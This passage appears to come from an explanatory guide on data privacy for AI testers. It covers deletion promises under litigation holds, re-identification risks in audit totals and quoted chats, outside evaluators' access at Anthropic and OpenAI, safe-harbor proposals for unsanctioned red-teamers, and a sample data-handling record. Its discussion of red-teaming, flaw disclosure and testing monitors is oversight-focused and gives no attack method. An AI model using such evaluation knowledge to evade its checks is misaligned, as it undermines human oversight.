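Testers should promise to delete data by a given date unless a court orders otherwise, and to tell people if that happens. This is more honest than promising unconditional deletion. The preservation order did not affect zero-retention customers' messages because those messages were never stored. A tester who needs only a count can get the same protection by not storing the records. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, similarly argued that companies should keep data no longer than they need it.

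US law generally requires an organisation that expects a lawsuit to keep relevant evidence, so deleting test data after a complaint can look like a cover-up. Deletion on a schedule set long before the complaint is much easier to defend, but even that has to stop for relevant data once a lawsuit looks likely.

### What to publish

Totals can expose people even when each table looks safe on its own. Suppose an audit reports that a tool rejected 212 members of a group. One of them withdraws her data, and the corrected report gives 211. Anyone who knows that she withdrew can work out that the tool rejected her. Rounding to the nearest ten, as the Dutch statistics office did for the DUO audit, would usually hide the change. Before publishing, the tester should check for cells with very small counts and for pairs of tables that differ by only one or two people.

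Quoting a chatbot conversation can also identify the user, because a striking sentence may appear in their public posts. If a search engine can find the author from the sentence, the tester should paraphrase it or invent a similar one. Paraphrasing from the start is safer, because searching for the sentence could reveal private text to the search company.

### What outside evaluators can see

If only the company can see the data, the public has to trust its account of the result. In 2026 two leading AI companies gave outsiders more access. One of them, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

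OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

It is unclear whether either arrangement lets evaluators read users' conversations. Employee-like access might not include them, because a company may bar most of its own employees from reading them too. For an earlier review of Anthropic's risk report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). All of this was information about the company. When METR studied Claude users' conversations in spring 2026, it saw only summaries of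 groups of conversations.

Evaluators can answer many safety questions without real conversations. To find out whether a monitor works, for example, they can inspect it and run it on invented cases. But checking an automated grader's decisions requires real conversations. A company could let one or two evaluators do this on its own computers, using conversations from users who have agreed, and let them take away only the error rates.

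Thieves can also target evaluators. METR reports that it had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information. The potential harm would have been much greater if METR had been sent raw conversations.

#### Testers whom nobody invited

Journalists and academics often test AI systems without the company's permission, and the company can respond by closing their accounts or suing them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows established rules for disclosing flaws. Since a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal by their prompts, they suggested that universities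 or other independent bodies could vet researchers, or that companies could offer a fair appeal against suspensions.

More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea, but progress has been slow. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for researchers who bypass AI systems' technical protections. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect the people who report flaws, and a way to pass reports between companies, because one trick often works on several models. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise that companies can adopt.

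These promises are useful, but each binds only the company that makes it, so they wouldn't protect a tester from prosecution over child abuse images or from a complaint by someone whose address the test revealed.

### The record an auditor should demand

A tester should be able to describe on one page how it handled the data. The example below is for the Amsterdam company that compared how often its CV-ranking tool recommended applicants from two ethnic groups.

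| Entry | Example | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether the tool recommends minority applicants for interview less often than majority applicants | "To improve fairness" |
| Source | 6,000 answers to a voluntary question put to 8,000 applicants | No count of the people who didn't answer |
| Legal ground | Article 4a(2), with legitimate interests as the ordinary legal basis | Consent from people who couldn't safely refuse |
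| Substitute considered | Invented CVs, which can't show real applicants' outcomes, and official totals, which don't exist for these applicants | A reason written after the test |
| Access | Two named analysts, on a company server that recruiters can't reach; the outside auditor gets only totals | "The data team" |
| Deletion date | 30 June 2027, or when the company has corrected the bias if sooner, with a named person responsible | "When no longer needed" |
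| Limits on the conclusion | Leaves out the 2,000 applicants who didn't answer, and doesn't show what caused the gap | "The tool is fair" |

The auditor should compare the page with the access log, the deletion log and the date the tester wrote each entry. If a court order delays deletion, the tester should add the reason, the new deletion date and the names of the people who can still open the file.
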